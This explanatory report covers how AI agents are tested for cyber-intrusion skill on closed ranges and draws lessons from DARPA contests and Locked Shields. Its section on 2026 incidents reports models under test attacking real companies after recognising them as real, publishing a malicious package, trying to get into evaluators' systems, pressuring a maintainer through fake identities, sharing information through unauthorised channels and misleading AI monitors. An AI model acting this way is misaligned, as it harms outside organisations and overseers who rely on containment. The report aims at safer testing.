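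Monitoring is easier on a closed range than on a company network. Almost no legitimate traffic crosses the range's boundary, so a single unexpected packet is enough to raise an alarm.

### Sanitization after an event

After an event, the staff sanitize every device that the malicious code could have reached, even if no one saw an infection. They delete the used virtual machines and build new ones from a clean original. If the code broke out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor, they also need to clean the physical server.

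Malicious code can remain on a physical server after its disks are erased. Standard erasure methods are meant to stop anyone from recovering secrets, but a range also has to ensure that no hostile code can run again. An erased disk still has firmware, which runs on the disk's own processor. In 2015, the security company Kaspersky described spying software that rewrote this firmware and survived reformatting.

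Network cards, graphics cards and the motherboard also contain firmware. Most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server remotely and keeps working while the server is off. Switches, printers and industrial controllers belong on the list, and so do their settings, because an intruder may have added an account or changed a rule without altering any program.

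To verify a clean state, engineers compare each device with a record they made before the event:

1. They read the firmware out of the chip, preferably with an external reader. Compromised firmware could give a false answer to software that asks for its contents.
2. They calculate a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the contents changes, and compare it with the recorded one.
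3. They start the machine from trusted media, reinstall its software and compare its settings with the saved configuration.
4. They leave the machine running on an isolated network and watch for traffic that it has no reason to send.

A matching hash covers only the memory that the engineers read. If they cannot read a component, they can either replace it or restrict the device to events with the same level of risk.

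An AI test with 29 runs would be very slow if the staff fully sanitized the range after every run. Rebuilding the virtual machines is normally enough between runs, with full sanitization at the end of the event or after any sign that an agent reached the hypervisor.

### DETER and the worm that needs the internet

Some malicious code does little in a sealed network. A worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, may first contact a control server on the internet and wait for commands. Researchers who cut the worm off from the internet will only see it wait, but connecting it may let it infect other people's computers.

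The University of Southern California and its partners faced this problem on DETER, a security research test bed they opened in 2004 with US government funding. In 2008, DETER's researchers proposed combining two sets of limits. The experimenter limits what the experiment can do, and the test bed limits what can cross its boundary. Neither set has to make the experiment safe by itself, as long as the two together do.

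Suppose a worm spreads only through Windows file sharing and contacts its control server through ordinary web requests. The server often changes its address, so the test bed cannot allow just one address. The experimenter uses one version of the worm that analysts have already taken apart, and disables its ability to install updates. The test bed blocks file sharing at the boundary but lets web requests through at a low rate. The worm can then reach its server but cannot infect machines outside the test bed. If the experimenter left updates enabled, one could enable the worm to spread through web requests, and if the test bed did not block file sharing, the worm would spread that way.

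Let *E* be the set of actions that the limited experiment can take, *T* the set that the test bed lets across its boundary, and *S* the set that cannot harm outsiders. The guarantee is *E* ∩ *T* ⊆ *S*, meaning that every action both limits allow is harmless to outsiders. If the experimenter knows nothing about the experiment, *E* includes every possible action, so *T* alone has to be safe, which in practice means isolating the test bed almost completely.

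An AI agent is close to this extreme. An instruction such as "attack only these machines" limits *E* only if the model obeys, and nobody can yet prove by inspecting a model that it will. The boundary of the range therefore has to provide almost all of the guarantee.

### Connecting a model to a closed range

Like the worm, an agent usually needs outside contact, in its case with the model in the developer's data centre. A range can easily record all of this traffic, which amounts to about 1,300 tokens, or roughly 5 kilobytes of text, per second at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. Filtering it is harder, because the messages can contain any text and many of the returned commands are attacks by design.

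One option is to remove the outside link by bringing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, into the range. As a precedent, OpenAI's models went onto Venado, a supercomputer for classified work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in 2025. But the developer has to trust the range with its most valuable secret, and the agent must not be able to reach the server that holds its weights.

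Hosting a model is also expensive. Developers rarely publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill a terabyte of memory. It would need at least one server with eight high-end AI chips, which would cost several hundred thousand dollars. If 29 runs took place at once at Astra's pace, the hardware would have to process about 38,000 tokens per second, which might take several such servers. The same 29 runs through the developer's own service would cost about $4,900 at the median cost AISI reported.

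The cheapest option is a filtered relay, a small program at the boundary that forwards requests to the model and blocks all other traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends this kind of restriction to outside testers. By default, the only permitted connection is to the model's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. The access keys stay outside the test environment, so the agent cannot copy them. The tester should also switch off any web search the developer offers with the model, because the agent could use it to reach the internet through the permitted connection.

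A relay is software, so it may have flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test reached the internet through an internal service that had limited access for downloading software. A relay should therefore do as little as possible, and each copy of the network should have its own.

A cleared cloud region is a group of data centres that a government has approved for classified work and that has no internet connection. A model running there can exchange data with the range over a link between the two approved sites. Microsoft put GPT-4 into such a cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024. The developer of an unreleased model would first have to install it there, which could use up much of the American framework's 30 days.

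| Option | Security | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights inside the range | No outside link, but the developer risks theft of the model | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Exact version if the developer agrees; may run more slowly |
| Filtered relay | One outside link; the developer's servers receive everything the agent sees | Low | Exact version at normal speed |
| Cleared cloud region | No internet link; both sites have government approval | High, with long preparation | The newest version may not be available |

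A relay is good enough for the plan's fictional office network because that network contains no secrets. On a copy of a classified network, a relay would send secret details to a company, so the tester would need one of the other options.

None of the three gives the agent access to the open internet, which real attackers use to find tools and instructions. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), some security experts think sealed tests may hide what models can do, and the head of the testing company Irregular has suggested controlled access for certain models. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy show that a sealed test can still reveal very high skill. A failure in a sealed test is harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed only because it lacked a tool. The range can reduce this doubt by providing local copies of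 common tools and manuals.

### Models that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers and AISI disclosed that models under test had acted against real systems. Most cases happened in tests built by Irregular.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

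- The fictional target in one test shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the system was real but did not stop.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

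In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The first review had missed a set of runs with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models seemed to treat everything as simulated. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with stronger evidence that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. Even the internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

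Other developers reported similar cases. According to CTV News, Meta said in August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had mistaken a real website for the simulated target. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that, during tests in May, Gemini gained access to three websites that it mistook for part of the test. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said it stopped each time it identified them as belonging to real companies.

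Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a little-known real domain. But Anthropic's first three cases involved three different scenarios, so the open internet connection was a broader problem than that one matching name.

Irregular also reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 29 runs on a network with an open connection would have at most a 0.3 per cent chance of producing an incident. A tester who sees no escape in those runs has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the network is closed, and has to test the connection directly.

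AISI had two cases of its own. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, describes one in which a misconfiguration had made a task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. AISI found no damage or leak, but said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

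The other case began on 25 July, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Some prompts had misled the agent into believing that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

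### What range practice would have caught

A closed government range would probably have prevented all the cases at Irregular. With no route to the internet, a shared name could not have led outside the range, and the first attempt to leave would have raised an alarm. A written test specification would also have made a misunderstanding between the two companies less likely. But both already believed the network was closed, so the useful part of range practice is the requirement that someone check this before the attack starts.

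AISI's late July test was different because the internet access was intentional. Managers of a closed range would have asked for a justification for it, and AISI now requires one too.

Established practice offers less protection against an attacker that, unlike a human red team, keeps going after it recognises a real target. Testers can give an agent clearer boundaries, and Anthropic advises them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the agent does have access, the second sentence gives it a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

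Monitoring the agent is also harder than monitoring the boundary. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. An AI monitor can judge the context by reading the model's reasoning, but that reasoning can mislead it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors caught these behaviours reliably. An alarm at the boundary should therefore depend on the traffic, not on the agent's explanation of it.

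Impossible tasks are a special problem with AI agents because, unlike worms, they can search harder when they fail. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. A cooperative assessment before the scored runs would find many impossible tasks.

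The unauthorised channel shows a risk of running many copies at once. In AISI's test too, agents used accounts and files that agents in other runs had left online. Separate copies should therefore not share any service that an agent can write to.

The checklist below for a new test is based on these cases. "Partly" means range staff already do something similar but would have to adapt it.

| Check before the run | Case behind it | Established practice |
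|---|---|---|
| Try every route to the internet from inside; only the model link may work | Irregular's open connection | Yes |
| Have the tester, range and developer sign one description of network access and safeguards | Misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular | Yes |
| Justify any internet access in writing and limit it to named services | AISI's test of 25–28 July | Yes |
| Have people solve the task by the intended route, in its final configuration | AISI's impossible task | Partly |
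| Compare fictional names and addresses with real ones again | Real website with the target's name | Partly |
| Confirm that a forbidden connection stops the run and alerts a person | AISI's late detection | Partly |
| Remove shared services and anything left by earlier runs | Messages between agents at OpenAI and AISI | Partly |
| State targets and limits as instructions, and give the agent a way to stop | Anthropic's prompts; Opus 4.6's failure to abort | Partly |
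| Keep access keys outside the network and switch off the developer's web tools | Precaution for the model link | Partly |
| Ask the model to look for a way out, under close supervision in a second sealed environment | OpenAI's breakout | No |

Anthropic recommends doing the last check thoroughly before a series of runs. A script can repeat the connection and alarm tests each time the network starts, in case a changed setting may have reopened a link that was closed the day before.

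## DARPA's two contests for automated hacking systems

DARPA put automated attackers on a closed network ten years before AISI tested models on Zero Energy. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, seven machines attacked and defended small programs without human help. In the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real software. Neither contest tested whether a machine could move through a network, but the organisers had to score automated attackers fairly and show that nobody had helped the machines, as AI testers must.

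### Seven machines behind an air gap

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a capture-the-flag game in which every player ran the same vulnerable services on its own server and tried to break into the others' copies. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams entered. In the June 2015 qualifier, the machines had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar programs. Seven of them advanced to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

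The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest. Programs use system calls to have the operating system do things for them, such as open a file. Linux has more than 300 of these calls. DECREE has seven, according to *cb-multios*, a later project that adapted the contest's programs to ordinary computers. With so few calls, a DECREE program cannot open files. LegitBS, the group that then ran the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, explains in *What is DECREE?* (2016) that the restriction also makes a program carry out exactly the same instructions every time it runs with the same starting conditions and input.

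DARPA isolated the machines to prove that they were playing without human help. Under the rules in DARPA's *Event Information for Finalists* (2016), teams lost remote access on the afternoon before the final. If a machine failed badly, referees could try to reinstall it from a disc the team had supplied, but the team could not help. The machines might have to play several games after the cut-off, with no notice of which one counted. People testing an AI agent could likewise hide which run is scored if the agent might behave differently in that run.

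Staff removed every wireless device and every cable that crossed the boundary, and a robot carried data out on discs. The referees logged faults as they happened, including the failure of the backup robot about 45 minutes before the start (DARPA, *EventLogCfe*, 2016).

DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) also contained cryptographic hashes of the scoring formula and the schedule of challenges. The hashes kept both secret but allowed anyone to check later that DARPA had not changed the formula or the schedule. Someone testing an AI can likewise publish a hash of a secret test plan before the first run.

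### Scoring one round

The final had 96 rounds of about four and a half minutes each. In every round, the referee's software sent each service thousands of ordinary requests with the players' attacks mixed in. An attack succeeded if it crashed the service with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which represented taking over a program, or if it read four bytes from a protected page of memory, which represented stealing a secret.

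For each service in each round, a machine earned 100 × *A* × *S* × *E* points. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how the organisers set the three factors:

- *A*, availability, ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two marks, one for passing functional tests and one for using little time and memory. It was 0 in any round in which the machine replaced the service with a patched version.
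- *S*, security, was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did.
- *E*, evaluation, was 1 + *k*/6, where *k* was the number of the six rivals that the machine attacked successfully.

Suppose a machine defends four services in one round.

| Service | Events in the round | *A* | *S* | *E* | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | No patch; the machine breaks into three rivals' copies | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
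| Chat | An earlier patch slows the service down | 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 180 |
| Game | A rival breaks in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Calendar | The machine installs a patch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **580** |

If rivals had attacked only the game, the machine would have scored 700 points by doing nothing. Its attacks on the mail service earned 100 extra points, but the slow patch lost it 20 and the new one lost it 200. Patching the game would have made more sense, because the machine would have lost 100 points in the first round and then gained 100 in every later round in which the attack would otherwise have worked.

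### The result and the match against humans

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. DARPA (2016) awarded second place to Xandra and third to Mechanical Phish.

Security researcher fuzyll used the released data in *the only winning move* (2016) to work out what an idle machine would have scored. In round 22, for example, 15 services were in play and players had working attacks on six of them. An idle machine would have scored 2,400 of a possible 6,000 points, while Mayhem scored 3,219, its best result in any round. Over the whole final, the idle machine would have finished third.

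| Machine | Total points |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Idle machine (calculated) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Highest possible score | 568,800 |

Mayhem itself did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too late. The idle machine's third place is not certain. As fuzyll points out, some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those attacks would have worked on an idle machine. About 40 more successful attacks would have dropped the machine to fourth.

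Price and colleagues report that players broke only 20 of the 82 services. Most patches therefore lost the machines points without stopping any attack, and nobody learned whether they would have worked. The qualifying event avoided this problem because the organisers ran their own known attacks against every patch, and a machine that blocked none of them scored zero. Price and colleagues think that using known attacks in the final would also have better shown how well the machines could patch.

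In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who managed the contest, called the result "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed. The final showed that machines could find, exploit and patch flaws in small programs that were new to them. It is much weaker evidence that their defences were worth having, because the winner's score was less than 5 per cent higher than an idle machine's would have been.

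Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in DEF CON's own contest. It came last with 72,047 points, 1,321 behind the next team, while the winners scored 113,555. According to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), Mayhem was ahead of human teams many times during the game. The contest used the Cyber Grand Challenge format and ran on DECREE, which favoured Mayhem. A team also earns many of its points in this format just by keeping its services running, so the gap in skill was probably larger than the gap in points.

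### What DECREE made measurable

DECREE programs behave the same way every time, and even the random numbers came from a generator with a known starting value, so the referees could rerun a round and expect the same scores. The DEF CON organisers used a similar format. When they discovered that their system had not rerun players' attacks in later rounds as promised, they were able to rerun the game afterwards and correct the scores.

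Elapsed time was the hardest thing to measure consistently. Tiny network delays made a large difference to the measured times of programs that finished almost at once, and the organisers got repeatable times only after changing the operating system of their own infrastructure. Price and colleagues advise other organisers not to score elapsed time at all. AI testers who report elapsed time should also give token counts, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

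The simplicity of the programs also distorted the contest. Some used so little that one extra page of memory could reduce their availability to zero. The organisers therefore padded them with an unused PDF file and a pointless calculation. Teams discovered the padding, removed it and used the space for general-purpose defences, which the organisers had wanted to discourage.

Other tricks exploited the infrastructure. One team's attacks went into an endless loop after scoring, which slowed the rival's other services. Another team added a fake flaw to its patches that could be exploited in common analysis environments but not on the contest's hardware, so rivals wasted attacks on it. The organisers had tried to prevent such gaming by keeping some details of the measurements secret, but this mainly led teams to guess wrong. An AI agent likewise needs to know exactly what counts as success, or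 a failure may only mean that it misunderstood the goal.

DECREE left out almost everything an intruder uses after the first successful attack. It had no files to search, no user accounts and no stored passwords. Players submitted their attacks to the referee, who ran them, so players had no control over the servers they attacked.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

For the second contest, DARPA and the American health research agency ARPA-H gave teams the source code of real open-source projects with new flaws inserted. According to *Direction for Detection* (2024), the projects included the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and Jenkins, a tool for building software. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven.

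Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final, held in August 2025. Many of them belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, but they also include members of two other finalist teams and staff of the company that organised the contest. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the new flaws would not be in language models' training data.

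Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that the systems had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed to build the systems. An AI agent on a range with a filtered relay would work under similar conditions.

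For each flaw, a system could earn points in several ways:

| Task | Points |
|---|---|
| Prove the flaw with an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing it | 1 to 2 |
| Repair the flaw without breaking the program | 3 to 6 |
| Judge whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Link the findings about one flaw into a "bundle" | −7 to 7 |

For the first three tasks, a system earned full points if it answered at once and half if it waited until the deadline. Systems also lost points for submitting many wrong answers. A system lost 6 per cent of its points on a challenge if half of its submissions there were wrong, and 13 per cent if 60 per cent were wrong. This penalty decided second place, as the company Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before it was applied but finished 8.7 points behind.

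The organisers had also corrected a scoring mistake from the semifinal. In that round, a system could earn points for repairing a flaw only if it had proved the flaw itself, so a system that repaired flaws well but was poor at finding them looked bad at both. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the proofs from all teams.

Most systems combined language models with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something goes wrong. To see how much the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on all 63 inserted flaws, and it found 34. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Many of these required complicated input formats, such as a PDF file containing a form, which random changes are unlikely to produce.

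### Flaws found, flaws repaired and the cost

DARPA counted a flaw as found or repaired if at least one system managed it. The figures for the semifinal come from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and those for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted flaws | 59 | 63 |
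| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first gave the number of flaws inserted in the final as 70 and later corrected it to 63, so older reports have lower percentages. The systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68 per cent of the 63 inserted and 80 per cent of the 54 they found. DARPA's corrected announcement still wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found.

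The systems certainly improved between the two events, but the table does not measure by how much, because the projects, flaws and rules also changed. The combined figures also overstate how well the individual systems did. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system that came second, found 28 flaws and repaired 19, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 repairs in the final, compared with DARPA's 18 and 11. The higher flaw count may include flaws confirmed after the announcement. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams kept looking for flaws after the contest to earn a share of $1.4 million in extra prizes, and that by March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects.

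DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but repairing a flaw cost far more. Buttercup spent $39,600, or roughly $2,100 for each flaw it repaired, not counting development. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but Zhang and colleagues' figures add up to only 590 scored submissions, right or wrong, excluding duplicates. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one faulty system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

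Reliability affected the ranking more than skill did. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, almost 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working throughout. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped gaining points partway through, probably because one project filled their disks with about a terabyte of compiled files. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

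Automatic scoring also accepted some incorrect repairs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was given the inserted flaws to repair, and 53 of its repairs passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Success in an intrusion test is easier to verify, because the agent either has the administrator's password hash or doesn't.

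### What an AI intrusion test can borrow

A high score in either contest does not measure skill at intrusion, because both covered only flaws in programs, which are one part of an intrusion. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a crash was usually enough to prove a flaw, and turning a crash into control of a machine can be much harder. An agent that won either contest could still get stuck on the first desktop of an office network. Some intrusions don't require exploiting a program flaw at all, since an agent could take over the whole office with a password from a forgotten file.

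The contests' methods are more useful to an AI tester than their scores. A tester can easily copy the identical starting conditions by giving every agent the same network, tools and budget. But agents with equal budgets may spend different amounts. In the AI Cyber Challenge, total spending ranged from $7,800 to $103,300 per team, and the teams that spent more on language models generally finished higher. A tester should therefore report what each agent used.

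A test can be repeated exactly on DECREE but not on an emulated office network, because Windows runs background jobs at varying times. People testing AI on such a network therefore still need many runs, and the contests are a poor guide to planning them because DARPA held each scored final only once. The 2016 final had 96 rounds, but the machines kept their patches and attacks from one round to the next, so the rounds were not separate trials.

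Inserted flaws made it possible to calculate a success rate, such as 54 out of 63. Nobody can calculate one for the 18 real flaws, because nobody knows how many the systems missed. A range could use both kinds of flaw by planting several routes to the account server and separately counting any route its designers did not plan.

The idle machine's third place also suggests an easy check for AI tests. Before testing an agent, the tester can run a simple script that tries default passwords and well-known attacks. If the script reaches the goal, an agent's success on the same network is weak evidence of its skill.

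DARPA penalised machines for breaking services, and organisers of live-fire exercises also check whether services stay up. This damage is worth measuring in a safety test, but the tester should report it separately from the agent's success rather than multiply the two into one score. An agent that crashes the mail server on its way to the account server is clumsy but still dangerous, and a multiplied score could hide that danger. In DARPA's qualifying event, which used such a formula, a machine that attacked perfectly but blocked no attacks scored zero.

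Public release allowed outsiders to check DARPA's results. DARPA published the data from the 2016 final, which fuzyll needed to calculate the idle machine's score. In *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017), Ryan Stortz complained that the release lacked the core of the final's operating system and the code that measured the scores. For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA required all finalists to publish their systems. Zhang and colleagues had the code and the full competition database, but they often could not tell whether a system had missed a flaw because it lacked the ability or because it had stopped working. The organisers had designed the logs for following the contest live, so anyone testing AI intrusion should decide before the first run what to record for later analysis.

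AI testers have to keep solutions away from future models, but they could release a scenario and its logs after replacing it with a harder one. AISI would lose little by doing this with The Last Ones.

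## One-off exercises compared with repeated runs

Locked Shields, the world's largest live-fire cyber exercise, takes place once a year, while an AI intrusion test needs dozens of runs. An AI agent's score in the exercise would be poor evidence of its ability. A government might still want to enter an agent, because skilled people defend the networks during the attack, which AISI's published range tests lacked. An exercise can also answer some questions that repeated runs leave open.

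### How Locked Shields works

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, started the Locked Shields exercise in 2010. That year, 60 people from four nations took part (Kovacs, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). The April 2026 exercise had more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, and 16 teams defended networks against about 8,000 attacks over two days (CCDCOE, *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn*, 2026). If the organisers spread the attacks evenly, each team faced about 500.

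*Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), a case study by researchers who helped to run the exercise, describes the format. The fictional island state of Berylia is under attack from its neighbour Crimsonia, and each blue team plays a rapid-reaction team sent to help. All blue teams receive networks with the same layout, with systems ranging from office computers to industrial equipment. They have one day to study their network before two days of attacks.

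During the attacks, a blue team has to keep services running, write situation reports, search files for traces of intruders, and deal with lawyers and the press. Some networks depend on each other, so one team may have to open a connection that a neighbouring team needs to distribute power.

The organisers work in teams too. Besides the red team, a green team builds and maintains the infrastructure, a yellow team evaluates reports, and a white team controls the exercise and plays the ordinary users. If an attack depends on an employee opening a malicious file, the red team asks someone in the white team to open it, on the assumption that the deception worked. An AI agent that got its foothold this way would not have shown that it can deceive anyone.

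### How the organisers score a team

Each blue team starts with a number of points and loses some when things go wrong. Technical work accounts for 65 to 75 per cent of the score, and reports, legal questions and media work make up the rest. Uptime counts as much as resisting attacks, because otherwise a team could protect its systems by switching them off.

Programs regularly check whether each service responds. People also try to use the services, since a team could pass the automated checks with a useless dummy. An S-shaped formula converts uptime into points. A short outage loses a team few points and a longer one many more, but once a service is almost always down, further downtime has little effect on the score.

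Blue teams can reach similar totals in different ways. The case study compares three teams with very similar totals. Two kept their services running well but stopped fewer attacks. The third stopped more attacks but lost uptime, most likely because of its own defensive measures.

Participants often dispute the scores. *The Concept of Cyber Defence Exercises (CDX)* (2019) attributes this to the white team's discretion in scoring and mentions that Cyber Europe, the EU cybersecurity agency's exercise, does not use scores.

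### AI in the exercises of 2025 and 2026

Public accounts of AI in these exercises describe what people used it for, but seldom how well it worked. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) lists "AI-driven narratives" among that year's new features without explaining them. In 2026 the centre announced that partners had helped to integrate AI across key components of the exercise, again without details. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that after the exercise a CCDCOE representative called language models a "massive force multiplier" for attack and defence, which is an organiser's impression rather than a measurement.

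The most specific information is about the Partners' Run, a rehearsal in March 2026 for companies, universities and defence organisations. *Warm-up for NATO CCDCOE Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026), an account by USTP, a participating university, reports 16 teams and about 6,000 attacks. One team was a Joint AI Research Team from CCDCOE, the Netherlands Defence Academy and the Swiss defence agency armasuisse.

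Mauno Pihelgas, who has played for that team, described its work on the forum of Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software. The team has used Locked Shields to explore whether AI agents can sort alerts, add context to them and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same weakness, and the agent on each found it separately, at slightly different times. Pihelgas concluded that agents would work faster if they shared what they knew. His account is that of a company participant and includes no detection rates or comparison with people working alone.

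The United States used AI on the attacking side of its yearly Cyber Flag exercise, held from 13 to 31 July 2026. More than 600 people from over 20 nations defended fictional networks on the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, the US military's training range. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise* (2026), the organisers expanded their use of AI to imitate the enemy more realistically. It is unclear from the announcement whether the AI chose its own steps or only helped human attackers.

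CCDCOE's other exercise, Crossed Swords, trains people in offensive operations. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November 2026 exercise introduced AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted defenders access to AI for security work. More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026).

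The participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate agents, with an emphasis on human oversight (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*, 2026, citing a post by OpenAI). OpenAI helped the operators, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026). Of all these exercises, this one came closest to an AI intrusion test. The evaluation results do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how often the agents succeeded or how much people helped them.

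### Why an exercise score does not measure an agent

Locked Shields scores the defending blue teams, so an agent on the red team would have no score of its own. The points that blue teams lost to it would depend on how well they defended.

An agent on a blue team would be scored together with many people and products. In a company account, Airbus (2026) reports that it supported the joint team of Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland with two cyber defence products. The team finished among the top three, but its score does not show whether this was due to the products, the people or weaker attacks.

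As a measure of a team, the exercise is closer to one run than to 500, because the 500 or so attacks on the team hit the same network, in the same two days, with the same people defending it. If the team misconfigures a firewall on the first day, dozens of attacks may succeed for that one reason. At one exercise a year, starting in 2026, collecting 29 runs would take until 2054.

Comparing years doesn't solve this, because the exercise changes. There were 24 blue teams in 2023, according to DISA, the US defence agency that led the American team that year. There were 17 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. CCDCOE redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, and added an election system in 2026. SANS Institute, a training company that contributes to the exercise, added power generation in 2025 and expanded it a year later. If a team brought in an AI agent and rose from tenth place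 to third, any of these changes could have contributed.

Organisers can also help teams during an exercise, as in Locked Shields, where they can award bonus points to a team affected by an infrastructure fault. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a 40-person exercise modelled on Locked Shields, in which administrators helped teams in trouble in exchange for penalty points. Such help is sensible in training, since a team that gets stuck in the first hour learns little afterwards, but an agent that needs it in a test has not completed the task alone.

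Training also affects how hard the red team should attack. In the 40-person exercise, the red team followed a fixed scenario so that every team faced the same load. Locked Shields holds workshops to bring its attackers to a similar level, though *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* says that "treating all teams equally is impossible". The case study also notes that organisers could adapt tasks to a team's performance to help it learn, but does not report that Locked Shields does so. If a red team holds back against a struggling opponent or attacks a strong one harder, the scores move closer together and hide the difference a tester wants to measure.

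### What ten or twelve runs can establish

Repeated runs avoid most of these problems because the tester can keep the network, the rules and the agent the same. They still leave uncertainty about the agent's success rate, which testers usually express as a 95 per cent confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

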